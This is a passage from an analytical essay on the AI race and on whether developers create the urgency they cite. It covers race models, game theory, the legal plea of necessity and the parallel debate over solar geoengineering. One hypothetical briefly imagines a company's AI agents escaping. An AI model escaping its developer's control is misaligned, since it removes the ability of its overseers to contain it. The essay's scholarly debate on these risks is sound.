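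Anthis and colleagues recruited participants from people attending AI events on LinkedIn, and half of the participants lived in the United States. The interviews came before the debates of 2026, in which several heads of AI companies have described enormous benefits and mortal danger in the same essay or interview. These leaders don't fit the finding well. They may be unusual, or speaking about both may have become more common since 2023.

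### Do warnings about the future crowd out present harms?

Some critics think the argument between speeding up and stopping is a distraction. Oldenburg and Papyshev read DAIR as saying this of both MIRI's "existential panic" and Andreessen's "triumphalism". These critics are more concerned with surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers, which are already happening. DAIR wants the communities that AI affects to help decide what researchers build, and to be free to refuse a system altogether.

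It is reasonable to worry that warnings of human extinction can draw attention away from AI's current harms, because legislators have limited time and charities have limited money. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants can seem trivial next to extinction, although the applicants need help now and governments already know a good deal about how to provide it. A company might also prefer a hearing about hypothetical superintelligence to one about its current products.

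The charge applies differently to the two camps. Andreessen lists "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology, so he is openly hostile to much of the work that DAIR's supporters value. Campaigners for a ban mostly compete with that work for attention, and sometimes help it. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* begins its list of dangers with lost jobs and civil liberties and ends it with extinction.

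An accelerationist could say that disease is the greatest present harm, and that AI's critics are the ones neglecting it. That is a good reason to build medical AI and get it to patients, but it doesn't excuse an unfair hiring program, because that program doesn't help cure anyone.

Some evidence suggests that people can worry about AI's catastrophic risks and its immediate harms at the same time. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is evidence against the claim that frightening stories distract the public from immediate harms. It is weaker evidence about committees and funders, who have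 to divide a fixed amount of time or money.

Institutions can work on both present and future harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev give the example of Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies loss of control over advanced systems as well as misuse and bias. Some measures also address both. An outside evaluator with access to a model can test it for racial bias and for help with biological weapons, and a duty to report accidents would cover both small and large ones. Present and future harms do compete for money and staff when these are short, as does everything else a government pays for.

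### Which mistake could people correct?

A shared style of argument doesn't show that either camp is wrong. If one doctor says a patient will die without an operation today and another says the operation will kill him, they sound equally urgent, and we have to examine the patient to choose between them. The central claims about AI could both be true, since delay may lead to millions of deaths and haste puts everyone's life at risk. Bostrom accepts both claims and tries to weigh them.

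The two possible mistakes have different consequences, however. If the world waits and superintelligence would have been safe, many people will die who might have lived, but the survivors can still build it, with whatever they have learned in the meantime. If someone builds it too early and it kills everyone, nobody will be left to try again.

This difference is also a problem for the gradual approach that Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer, in which governments run trials, observe the harm and adjust. They point out that nuclear regulators improved their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They concede that an AI catastrophe might allow no second chance, and leave open whether smaller failures would give enough warning. Trials and adjustment seem well suited to hiring programs and medical tools, where people can observe a failure and repair it.

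Accelerationists have a serious reply, that stopping might be irreversible too. Bostrom describes how a temporary pause could become permanent. He imagines someone who means to go swimming but keeps putting it off because the water is cold. Officials could keep postponing superintelligence in the same way, especially if they were always fairly young and healthy and had good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably end such a delay. But a single worldwide authority would have no competitors, and its enforcement powers might eventually become totalitarian.

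His objection therefore applies most strongly to MIRI's proposed worldwide ban. Still, later generations could end a ban by ceasing to enforce it, while extinction would be permanent. For anyone who cares about those generations, this is a strong reason to risk waiting too long rather than building too soon, provided that superintelligence is a real threat and the extra time would make it safer. Someone who counts only people alive today has much less reason to accept the risk of waiting too long, because those who die during the wait can't benefit from a later decision to build.

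## Do racing developers create the emergency they cite?

Accelerationists and campaigners for a ban both treat the speed of AI development as something they must respond to. Much of that speed comes from developers reacting to one another. Self-generated urgency is time pressure that people create through their own actions and then cite as a reason to hurry.

### How the race feeds itself

Two competing developers can each truthfully say that the other is racing. One speeds up because its rival is close behind. Its next model alarms the rival, which speeds up too, and the first developer then cites the rival's progress as a reason to go even faster.

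An American advance in AI helped a Chinese company catch up, and the Chinese model was then used to argue for freeing American companies from rules. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, as the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. Four months later China's DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke his predecessor's order on AI safety, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

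Alarm and copying drive this loop. Alarm can create what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look threatening to another, whose response then seems to confirm the first country's fears. Arbel and Tokson think copying makes racing partly self-defeating. In 2017, Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models and train their own models on the answers. If followers learn this much from the leader, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers.

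Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades because the work depends on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI companies need those chips, so a follower that copies a method cannot always use it on the same scale.

### Money and automated research

Investors have paid for fast growth, which makes slowing down more expensive. In late May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and a few days later it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Quartz. In the same week as the filing, it said publicly that it would be good to have the option of slowing down. By late July about 40% of the American stock market and a third of American wealth depended on companies tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's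 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A slowdown that hurt those shares would therefore hurt many people outside AI companies. But investors don't punish every delay, since Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its short waits in November.

AI that does AI research tightens the loop further. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. This is a narrow test with a fixed goal. Even so, a company that holds back its best model for safety checks now also gives up a research tool, so it pays for caution twice. (A later section examines METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's progress has become.)

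Faster research also leaves less time between one model and the next. A company alarmed by a rival's release has fewer weeks to check whether the alarm is justified before it must decide how to respond.

### A model of corner-cutting

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much safety rival teams would give up to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster.

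Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n if there are n equal teams. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(e × n). If μ/(e × n) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

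Adding more teams makes this race more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win, so its carelessness is less likely to matter, but skipping a precaution still gives it the same advantage.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2. At that μ, capability can vary by up to twice the advantage a team gets from dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
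|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can then judge when cutting corners would benefit them. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to do so, since it has little chance of winning safely. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival can't be very careful without losing its advantage. Its safety level settles at its lead divided by the enmity, so a lead of 0.3 with an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.3. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to drop enough precautions to overtake.

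There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and μ is 10, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take chances in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak. When μ and enmity are both low, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. But no race in the model is safer than one in which teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own.

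In the model, reducing enmity always lowers the risk of disaster. With five teams that know nothing, halving enmity cuts that risk from 60% to 20%. The model excludes enmity above 1, which would mean that a team preferred disaster to a rival's victory, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

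These percentages are illustrative and don't estimate the real chance of disaster. The model also leaves out time, since each team chooses its safety level only once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest, however, that real teams might reach the equilibrium by cutting precautions a little at a time in response to each other. They thought researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Companies now publish test scores with every release, and outsiders rank the models within days, so the industry has probably moved towards the bottom row of the table.

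In the model, knowing how capable a rival is increases the danger, but knowing that a rival is keeping its safety promises could reduce it. The paper also warns that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other, so it doesn't follow that companies should hide everything from one another.

### Can talk of a race start one?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of race talk from the risks of an actual race, which could lead developers to neglect safety and could make war more likely. Talk of a race can do some of this harm on its own by making caution look like weakness. It can also start a race, because a government that hears a rival announce a plan to dominate AI has reason to prepare for the worst, whether or not the rival means it.

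The United States and China can each trace the AI race to a move by the other. Transformer dates American fears of losing the race to July 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten China's best player at the board game Go. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment".

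Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further in a 2026 book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote. He writes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and calls it a dangerous fiction, partly because it might come true. In another passage, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he says the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies. "Fiction" is too strong a word for the whole story, given Chinese companies' ambitions, but he is right that the American companies would be racing each other even if China had no such ambitions.

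He and three colleagues also traced who spread the story, and one of them described their findings for Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million defence deal three years earlier. These financial interests give companies a reason to repeat such warnings, but they don't show that the warnings were false or insincere.

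The best evidence that American talk of a race affects China is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If that is typical, race talk weakens the people in a rival country who might have slowed that country down.

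Nobody has shown that Beijing changed its spending because of American rhetoric. Chinese companies had commercial reasons to follow OpenAI, and American export controls on chips probably alarmed Chinese officials more than any speech. Rendall and colleagues are right to say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the story takes hold.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Many developers say they would slow down if the others did. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Axios called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated.

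Landemore and Tang (2026) disagree in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Landemore is a political scientist at Yale and Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador. They compare the race to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each could leave and be certain of catching a hare, but a hare is a poor meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he stops trusting the others to stay.

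The numbers below show what difference this makes. Two developers each choose whether to pace or race, and higher payoffs are better.

| Choices | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| Only one races | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other |

Let p be the chance that the other developer paces. In the stag hunt, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so when p is above 2/3. A developer who is 60% sure that its rival will pace will race, even though both would be better off if both paced. An inspector who raised the developer's confidence to 70% would lead it to pace without threatening anyone.

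In the prisoner's dilemma, racing has an expected payoff of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, where p is the probability that the rival paces. That is greater than the 4p expected from pacing for every possible p, so racing is the better choice even if the rival is certain to pace. Confidence that the rival will pace is therefore not enough, and someone would also have to make racing less attractive, for example with a fine. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the fine would have to exceed 2 to bring a cheat's average payoff from 5 to below 4.

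Whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose that pacing together is worth 4 and winning alone is worth 6, but the winner's AI may cause a disaster, which is worth 0. With a 10% chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 5.4 on average, more than pacing together, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 40% chance, racing alone is worth only 3.6, and the game is a stag hunt. The game changes when the chance of disaster is one in three. Landemore and Tang believe that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead "that might ruin everyone", but a developer who thinks the danger is small would not agree, and everyone else would have to take that developer into account.

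Trust is harder in larger groups. Suppose there are five developers and one racer is enough to spoil the agreement. A developer that is 90% confident that each of its four rivals will pace, independently of the others, can be only 66% confident that all four will, just short of the two thirds it needs.

A prisoner's dilemma is also less hopeless when the players meet repeatedly. Suppose they receive these payoffs every month for a year, and a developer who discovers cheating goes back to racing. If both pace all year, each earns 48. A developer who cheats undetected for k months earns 5 in each of them and 2 in each month after that, or 24 + 3k in total. Cheating beats pacing only if it stays hidden for more than eight months, which is a good reason for frequent inspections. This reasoning fails if a few months of secret racing would give the cheater a permanent advantage, because the other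 developer would have no chance to respond. People who expect recursive self-improvement to produce such an advantage therefore have reason to want inspections in place before it begins.

Landemore and Tang describe a domestic race within an international one. American companies compete with each other, and when anyone proposes binding rules, they answer that China would win. Landemore and Tang think the international race is the companies' best excuse for the domestic one. To reassure everyone, they want both verification and a witness whom all sides believe, and they doubt that evaluators can provide that reassurance if the companies hire them and write the risk thresholds. They propose a citizens' assembly as the witness, which a later section covers.

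Developers can also be too pessimistic about their rivals. In June, when Anthropic first proposed a coordinated pause, Scientific American quoted a prediction that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Three months later, Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's call for pacing. But he promised nothing that anyone could check, so competitors had little reason to change their expectations of him.

### Pleading an emergency you helped to make

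Suppose the race has created a real emergency, and a developer who helped to start the race now says there is no time for the usual precautions. International lawyers have a rule about a similar plea by governments. Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, lets a state plead necessity for breaking an obligation only if the breach is the sole way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The breach also must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation or of the world as a whole. A state can't use the plea at all if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

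The best-known case on the subject, Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros, concerned dams on the Danube that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty in 1977 to build. In May 1989 Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros because it feared environmental damage, including harm to Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice rejected its plea of "ecological necessity" in 1997, finding that the dangers were too uncertain in 1989 to count as imminent and that Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways. The court added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if it had proved its plea, because it had helped bring the situation about. Hungary had signed the treaty, asked for slower work in 1983 and faster work in early 1989, and then stopped three months later.

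The judges also said that a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain to happen. This would help someone who could prove that a rival was about to build a catastrophic AI, but few forecasts about AI are close to certain.

Article 25 binds states, and no court has applied it to an AI developer. But if it were used to test whether a plea is fair, it would count against a company that wants to skip safety checks because a competitor is close. Skipping the checks is not the only way to respond, since the company could seek an agreement instead. An unsafe model would also put other people's essential interests at risk, and the company helped create the race. Even when a plea succeeds, the state must resume meeting its obligation once the emergency ends and may have to pay for the damage. Companies that have asked for fewer rules because of the race have seldom offered similar commitments.

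Writers on criminal law have been more lenient towards people who cause their own emergencies. A hiker might carelessly start a forest fire, then burn a farmer's field to stop the fire reaching a village. A court that denied him a defence would punish him for saving the village and give the next hiker a reason to do nothing. The American law professor Paul Robinson argued in 1985 that courts should judge the two acts separately. On this view, the hiker was right to burn the field but should still answer for carelessly making it necessary. Under the Model Penal Code, which has influenced many American states, a person who recklessly created the emergency keeps the defence against charges that require intent, but loses it against charges for which recklessness is enough.

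Robinson's approach works well for some AI emergencies. If a company's agents escaped and it had to release an untested defensive tool within hours, the release might be right, but the company should still answer for the escape. The approach fits a continuing race less well because a developer who cites the race as a reason to go faster is still adding to the danger, whereas the hiker had stopped starting fires.

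### What developers can say in reply

Racing developers can answer that none of them made the race alone. The commission's commentary on Article 25 requires a state's contribution to be substantial, so a minor part in causing the emergency would not defeat the plea. Arbitrators have found this test hard to apply. After Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, it froze gas prices and foreign investors sued. In 2005 one tribunal, hearing a claim by the company CMS, found that Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis and rejected its plea of necessity. A year later another tribunal, hearing a different investor's claim over the same crisis, found no serious evidence that Argentina had contributed and excused its conduct over a period of nearly seventeen months.

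OpenAI and Anthropic have each repeatedly released models that rivals hurried to match, so neither could fairly call its contribution to the race minor, as a small laboratory that joined last year could. Their contributions can be substantial even though other developers contributed too. If every developer could escape responsibility by pointing to the others, nobody would be responsible for the race.

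Anthropic's more practical reply is its June 2026 objection to pausing alone. In a passage quoted in *What's Happening Now*, the company wrote that a lone pause "accomplishes much less" than a joint one because it mainly changes who is in front. A credible slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Quartz quotes the company's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever kept going could inherit the lead.

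Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark compared his position to driving a car with no brake, telling CNN that "all I have is a gas pedal". A developer in that position can still choose not to accelerate its own work.

How much a lone pause would achieve depends on how close the next developer is and how much it learns from the leader. If followers mostly copy, a pause by the leader slows them too. Amodei has conceded that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so stopping should slow it at least a little. If two companies are level, as Anthropic and OpenAI nearly were in November, a pause by either achieves much less. Armstrong and colleagues' model somewhat supports stopping alone, since going from five teams to four in the no-information case of the table reduces the risk from 60% to 50%. But the teams in that case are all equally careful. Anthropic fears that the most careful company would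 be the one to leave, and the model can't be used to tell whether that would be worse.

Even if Anthropic is right about pausing, its argument doesn't justify going at full speed. A company could stay level with its rivals without overtaking them, or keep its best model out of its own research for a while, as Anthropic has now promised to do for 14 days. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used the argument more broadly when the company dropped its commitment to pause. He said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *The AI Race*. Every company at the frontier could make the same argument about the others.

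The simplest reply is that a danger can be real even if the people warning about it caused it. If a factory owner neglects a boiler and then warns that it is about to explode, everyone should leave. His neglect is a reason not to put him in charge of another boiler, but it is not evidence that this one is safe, and he may know more about its condition than anyone else.

### What follows if the urgency is self-made

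Developers can't honestly present a deadline they helped to create as something that happened to them. Unlike a flood, a race slows down if enough of the racers do, so anyone who cites a race as a reason for haste should also say what has been done to slow it. A company that has tried to reach an agreement and failed has a much better case than one that never tried.

The objection is strongest against a developer who asks for an exemption. A company that wants lighter rules because a rival is close is asking the public to accept more risk so that it can do better in a race it helped create. The objection is much weaker against a developer who asks for limits on everyone, including itself. Amodei did this when he called for pacing, though he wanted American companies to keep their lead over China. His part in the race is a reason to let someone else write the rules, but it doesn't affect whether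 the rules are needed.

A company's estimate of how much time is left can be right even if the company is part of the race. A laboratory that is automating its own research may well be the first to know how fast the work is going. Outsiders have to check its figures, as they would with any source that has a stake in the matter.

Public promises could also test developers who say that only their rivals keep them racing. Each could promise to slow down by a stated amount if named competitors do the same and inspectors confirm it. *What's Happening Now* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he was open to a pause that applied to everyone. In a stag hunt, such a promise carries very little risk because it binds a developer only when the others have joined. If a developer refused to make one, even with inspections it trusted, the public would have good reason to think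 it preferred the race.

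## What does the emergency case for solar geoengineering teach about AI?

Some climate scientists once argued for solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight) much as people now argue about frontier AI. They said disaster might come suddenly and ordinary policy would be too slow, so a drastic remedy had to be ready. By 2015 many solar geoengineering researchers had turned against this argument, including some who still wanted to develop the technology. Several of their objections would apply to any supposed emergency.

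### The case for a fast remedy

Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet for a while because they throw reflective particles into the stratosphere. Aircraft could release similar particles deliberately, and temperatures might start to fall within months. Cutting emissions works much more slowly, because carbon dioxide can stay in circulation for thousands of years. Corbett (2022), in *The Climate Emergency and Solar Geoengineering*, compares the atmosphere to a bathtub with a clogged drain, where turning the tap half off only slows the rise of the water.

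*Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate* (Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues, 2015) traces the emergency argument to a 2006 article by the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen. He wrote that warming of 5°C would probably be catastrophic and that putting particles in the stratosphere might be the only remedy. In 2009 a report for the research group Novim defined a climate emergency as severe consequences that arrive too fast for even immediate emission cuts to avert most of them. The usual example was a tipping point, a threshold after which a change sustains itself. For instance, an ice sheet might shrink so much that it would keep collapsing even if the air stopped warming.

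Supporters concluded that governments should have solar geoengineering ready for emergencies. They often called it "Plan B", to be used if emission cuts failed. *The Political Economy of Geoengineering as Plan B* (Gunderson, 2020) cites earlier research that found this was the dominant way of presenting the idea. It also cites another study that found no direct counterargument to the emergency frame in the national debates of the United States, Britain and Germany.

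### Why researchers turned against it

In *'In case of emergency press here'*, Markusson, Ginn and colleagues (2014) asked whether a state could justify rapid geoengineering as a necessity under international law, the plea Hungary made over its Danube dams. The state would have to point to a "grave and imminent peril", but scientists cannot predict abrupt climate change well enough for it to do so reliably. Even if some scientists saw the change coming, they would need time to convince other scientists and then governments.

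Supporters of a fast remedy are tempted to use it before anyone can be sure of the danger, because waiting for certainty might leave it too late to act. Markusson and colleagues thought such pre-emptive arguments rested on very uncertain evidence and tended to close down deliberation. But they did not expect emergency rhetoric to disappear, and thought it would be dangerous to ignore or repress it. In a conference paper on the same subject, *In Case of Emergency Press Here*, Markusson suggested "points of no return" as a less misleading term than "climate emergency". He also warned that the effects of geoengineering were so uncertain that the technology could itself become an emergency.

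Sillmann and colleagues examined what would happen if a tipping point approached. Scientists have found early warning signs for some tipping points, but the signs work only if the climate changes slowly compared with the system being watched. Ice sheets and large forests respond so slowly that today's warming can push them past a tipping point before the signs appear. By the time anyone noticed that an ice sheet was tipping, it might be impossible to save, or governments might have to cool the planet far below its earlier temperature to bring the ice back. The West Antarctic ice sheet may already have tipped in the two decades before 2015 without anyone declaring an emergency.

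Some systems change fast enough to cause obvious alarm. A monsoon, for example, could shift abruptly and ruin harvests across a region. But particles in the stratosphere affect the whole planet and change rainfall, so they could make a regional crisis worse. Officials would have to choose the dose using the same climate models that had failed to predict the shift. If those models underestimate how strongly the climate responds, officials would probably cool the planet too much.

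It would also be hard to tell whether solar geoengineering had worked. If a flood followed, scientists might struggle to determine whether the cooling had caused it, and they could not easily prove that the cooling had prevented some other flood. The remaining option was to start before any emergency, simply because emissions were still high. Sillmann and colleagues compared this to pre-emptive war. Governments would take an enormous risk without knowing which disasters they had prevented or caused.

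A later experiment cast doubt on how quickly solar geoengineering would work. Pflüger, Wieners and colleagues (2024), in *Flawed Emergency Intervention*, simulated a century of very high emissions and tried two ways of limiting warming to 1.5°C. In one, particles hold the temperature steady from 2020. In the other, no particles are released until 2080, when a large dose brings the temperature back down. The late dose cooled the surface in about ten years, according to ECO Magazine's *Emergency Atmospheric Geoengineering Wouldn’t Save the Oceans*.

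The deep ocean stayed warm, however, which would keep sea levels higher. In two areas of the North Atlantic, dense surface water normally sinks deep each winter, and in the simulation this had stopped by about 2060. The late dose did not restart it by 2100, except in one area for a single year. Starting in 2020 kept the water sinking in one area and for about a decade longer in the other. Pflüger and colleagues used one climate model and deliberately extreme scenarios, so the dates are not forecasts. Still, a remedy that works quickly on the surface but slowly in the deep ocean is badly suited to some of the emergencies meant to justify it.

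### Horton's test

Joshua Horton, a Harvard researcher and one of Sillmann's co-authors, gathered objections to the emergency framing in *The Emergency Framing of Solar Geoengineering* (2015). They came from natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers, including both supporters and opponents of more research. Horton found that climate scientists had no agreed definition of a climate emergency. One possible meaning was a runaway greenhouse effect that would boil the oceans, but the evidence made that implausible, and tipping points were a better candidate.

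According to Horton, an emergency has three attributes:

1. High risk: a large loss is reasonably likely.
2. Urgency: the circumstances call for a rapid response.
3. Necessity: the proposed response is essential to avoiding the loss.

He then considered the ten or so regional tipping points that scientists thought plausible, such as the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet, the death of tropical forests and the disruption of monsoons. Relying on a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, he found that none was at once likely, highly damaging and abrupt. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice came closest, but experts thought the damage would be manageable. High risk requires both likelihood and damage, and urgency requires abruptness, so every candidate failed on risk or urgency before the question of necessity arose.

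Horton accepted that scientists might have overlooked a dangerous tipping point, but he still wanted to know whether solar geoengineering works, what its risks are, and whether people could adapt instead. He also asked whether the system has already tipped. If it has, can anyone reverse the change? If it hasn't, will scientists be able to detect warning signs? He thought small field trials could answer some of these questions, but expected many of the answers to remain imprecise and disputed.

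Someone would also have to declare the emergency. Leaving the decision to scientists would give unelected experts much power, and leaders have often abused emergency powers, as India's government did between 1975 and 1977. Horton believed that good institutions could limit such abuse, but he still saw the risk as another reason to drop the emergency argument.

He did not want to drop the technology. He preferred "peak shaving", in which governments would gradually introduce modest cooling while they cut emissions, and reduce the cooling as emissions fell. This would lessen the worst warming without requiring anyone to identify a sudden emergency.

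### Urgent without being sudden

Horton's verdict on tipping points relies on evidence from 2013. Six years later, Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Climate tipping points* that several tipping points involving ice were "dangerously close" and called for an emergency response. Timothy Lenton, the lead author, had also co-authored Sillmann's paper. He could believe there was an emergency and still reject the emergency case for solar geoengineering, because the response he wanted in 2019 was to limit warming to 1.5°C, mainly by cutting emissions.

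Lenton and colleagues also proposed a formula for an emergency, E:

E = p × D × τ / T

Here p is the probability of the bad outcome and D is the damage, so p × D is the risk. The reaction time, τ, is how long people need to respond to an alert, and T is the time left to avoid the outcome. If τ is greater than T, they have lost control. For example, if emissions take 30 years to eliminate and 20 years remain, τ/T is 1.5, and emission cuts alone are too late.

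The formula shows why solar geoengineering is attractive. If it took one year to work, τ/T would be only 0.05. But simulations by Pflüger and colleagues suggest that the reaction time depends on what people want to save. It may be about ten years for surface temperature and much longer for the deep ocean.

The formula does not include abruptness. An ice sheet may take centuries to melt, but people may have only a few years to save it. Corbett similarly argues that an asteroid discovered ten years before it will hit the Earth is an emergency from the start if building the defences would take most of that time. He thinks urgency means having too little time to prepare, however slowly the danger approaches. By this standard, some of the tipping points that Horton ruled out could be urgent.

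Robert Chris, who has written a book on geoengineering policy, defends solar geoengineering without calling climate change an emergency. In *Comments on Sillmann et al*, Chris (2023) argues that an emergency has to be unexpected, and climate change isn't. He still considers it urgent, and sees solar geoengineering as a way to prevent disaster by reducing the strain on the climate early. He thinks governments that wait for their present policies to fail will have waited too long. He also thinks Sillmann and her co-authors rely too much on the weakness of climate models, because researchers would learn from a series of increasingly large trials rather than go straight from a computer model to cooling the planet.

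Chris is right that prevention and rescue are different, and the ocean simulations support him. He is less fair to say that the paper deals almost entirely with extreme weather, because it begins with a detailed discussion of tipping points. The paper also considers early use, which it compares to pre-emptive war, and Chris agrees that such uses need constant scrutiny. His trials would help, but small ones could not show how the whole planet would respond.

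Corbett would keep calling solar geoengineering an emergency measure, because the term would at least put people on guard. He accepts that tipping points alone cannot justify declaring a climate emergency, because nobody can predict them with confidence. He thinks such a declaration is a political judgment about how much harm a society can bear. Many researchers now present solar geoengineering as ordinary risk management, but he doubts that the new name changes much. The technology would still alter every country's climate, and no institution has the authority to approve it.

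Corbett doesn't think the plea of necessity in international law would permit a country to cool the planet alone. The plea grew out of disputes between a few states over matters such as an unpaid debt or an oil spill, whereas solar geoengineering would affect everyone for decades. He looks instead to how democracies try to control emergency powers, by dividing four tasks among different institutions. Ideally, the legislature recognises the emergency and authorises a response, the executive carries it out, and the courts, the legislature and the public monitor it.

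### A remedy in search of an emergency

Young (2023), in *Considering stratospheric aerosol injections beyond an environmental frame*, suggests that having the technology could lead people to declare an emergency, the reverse of the order assumed so far. Climate change is hard for security officials to deal with because it has no single enemy and no quick solution. Aircraft spraying particles would give them something visible to do. After a deadly heatwave, a government might declare an emergency because it had the technology, whether or not scientists thought a threshold had been crossed.

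Young bases this argument on research into pre-emptive security, in which governments act against disasters they can imagine but can't predict. Officials who wait for proof risk being blamed if something terrible happens, so they may accept weak evidence and a dangerous remedy. She also expects powerful states to race for control of the technology, as they did with nuclear weapons. In most studies, the countries considered most likely to act alone are vulnerable ones such as India. She thinks the United States is at least as likely to do so, although it has suffered less from climate change, because it could withstand foreign pressure and might present its action as leadership. Nobody has yet tested her account against a real decision to cool the planet.

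Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* predicts that governments are more likely to use the technology in a "fake emergency" than a real one. Its author, who once supported research on geoengineering, now thinks its advocates have become more alarmed about the climate partly because they need to justify their solution. He also worries about termination shock. If a country cooled the planet for decades while carbon dioxide built up, and then stopped, most of the warming it had masked could arrive within one to five years.

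The essay calls the effects of climate change on societies marginal so far, a judgment many climate scientists would reject. But the two points about geoengineering do not depend on that judgment. People can exaggerate a real danger to promote their solution, and suddenly stopping geoengineering would be most harmful if the underlying warming were severe.

### Six questions about AI

These writers were discussing the climate. The rest of this section applies their questions to the AI arguments, a comparison they did not make.

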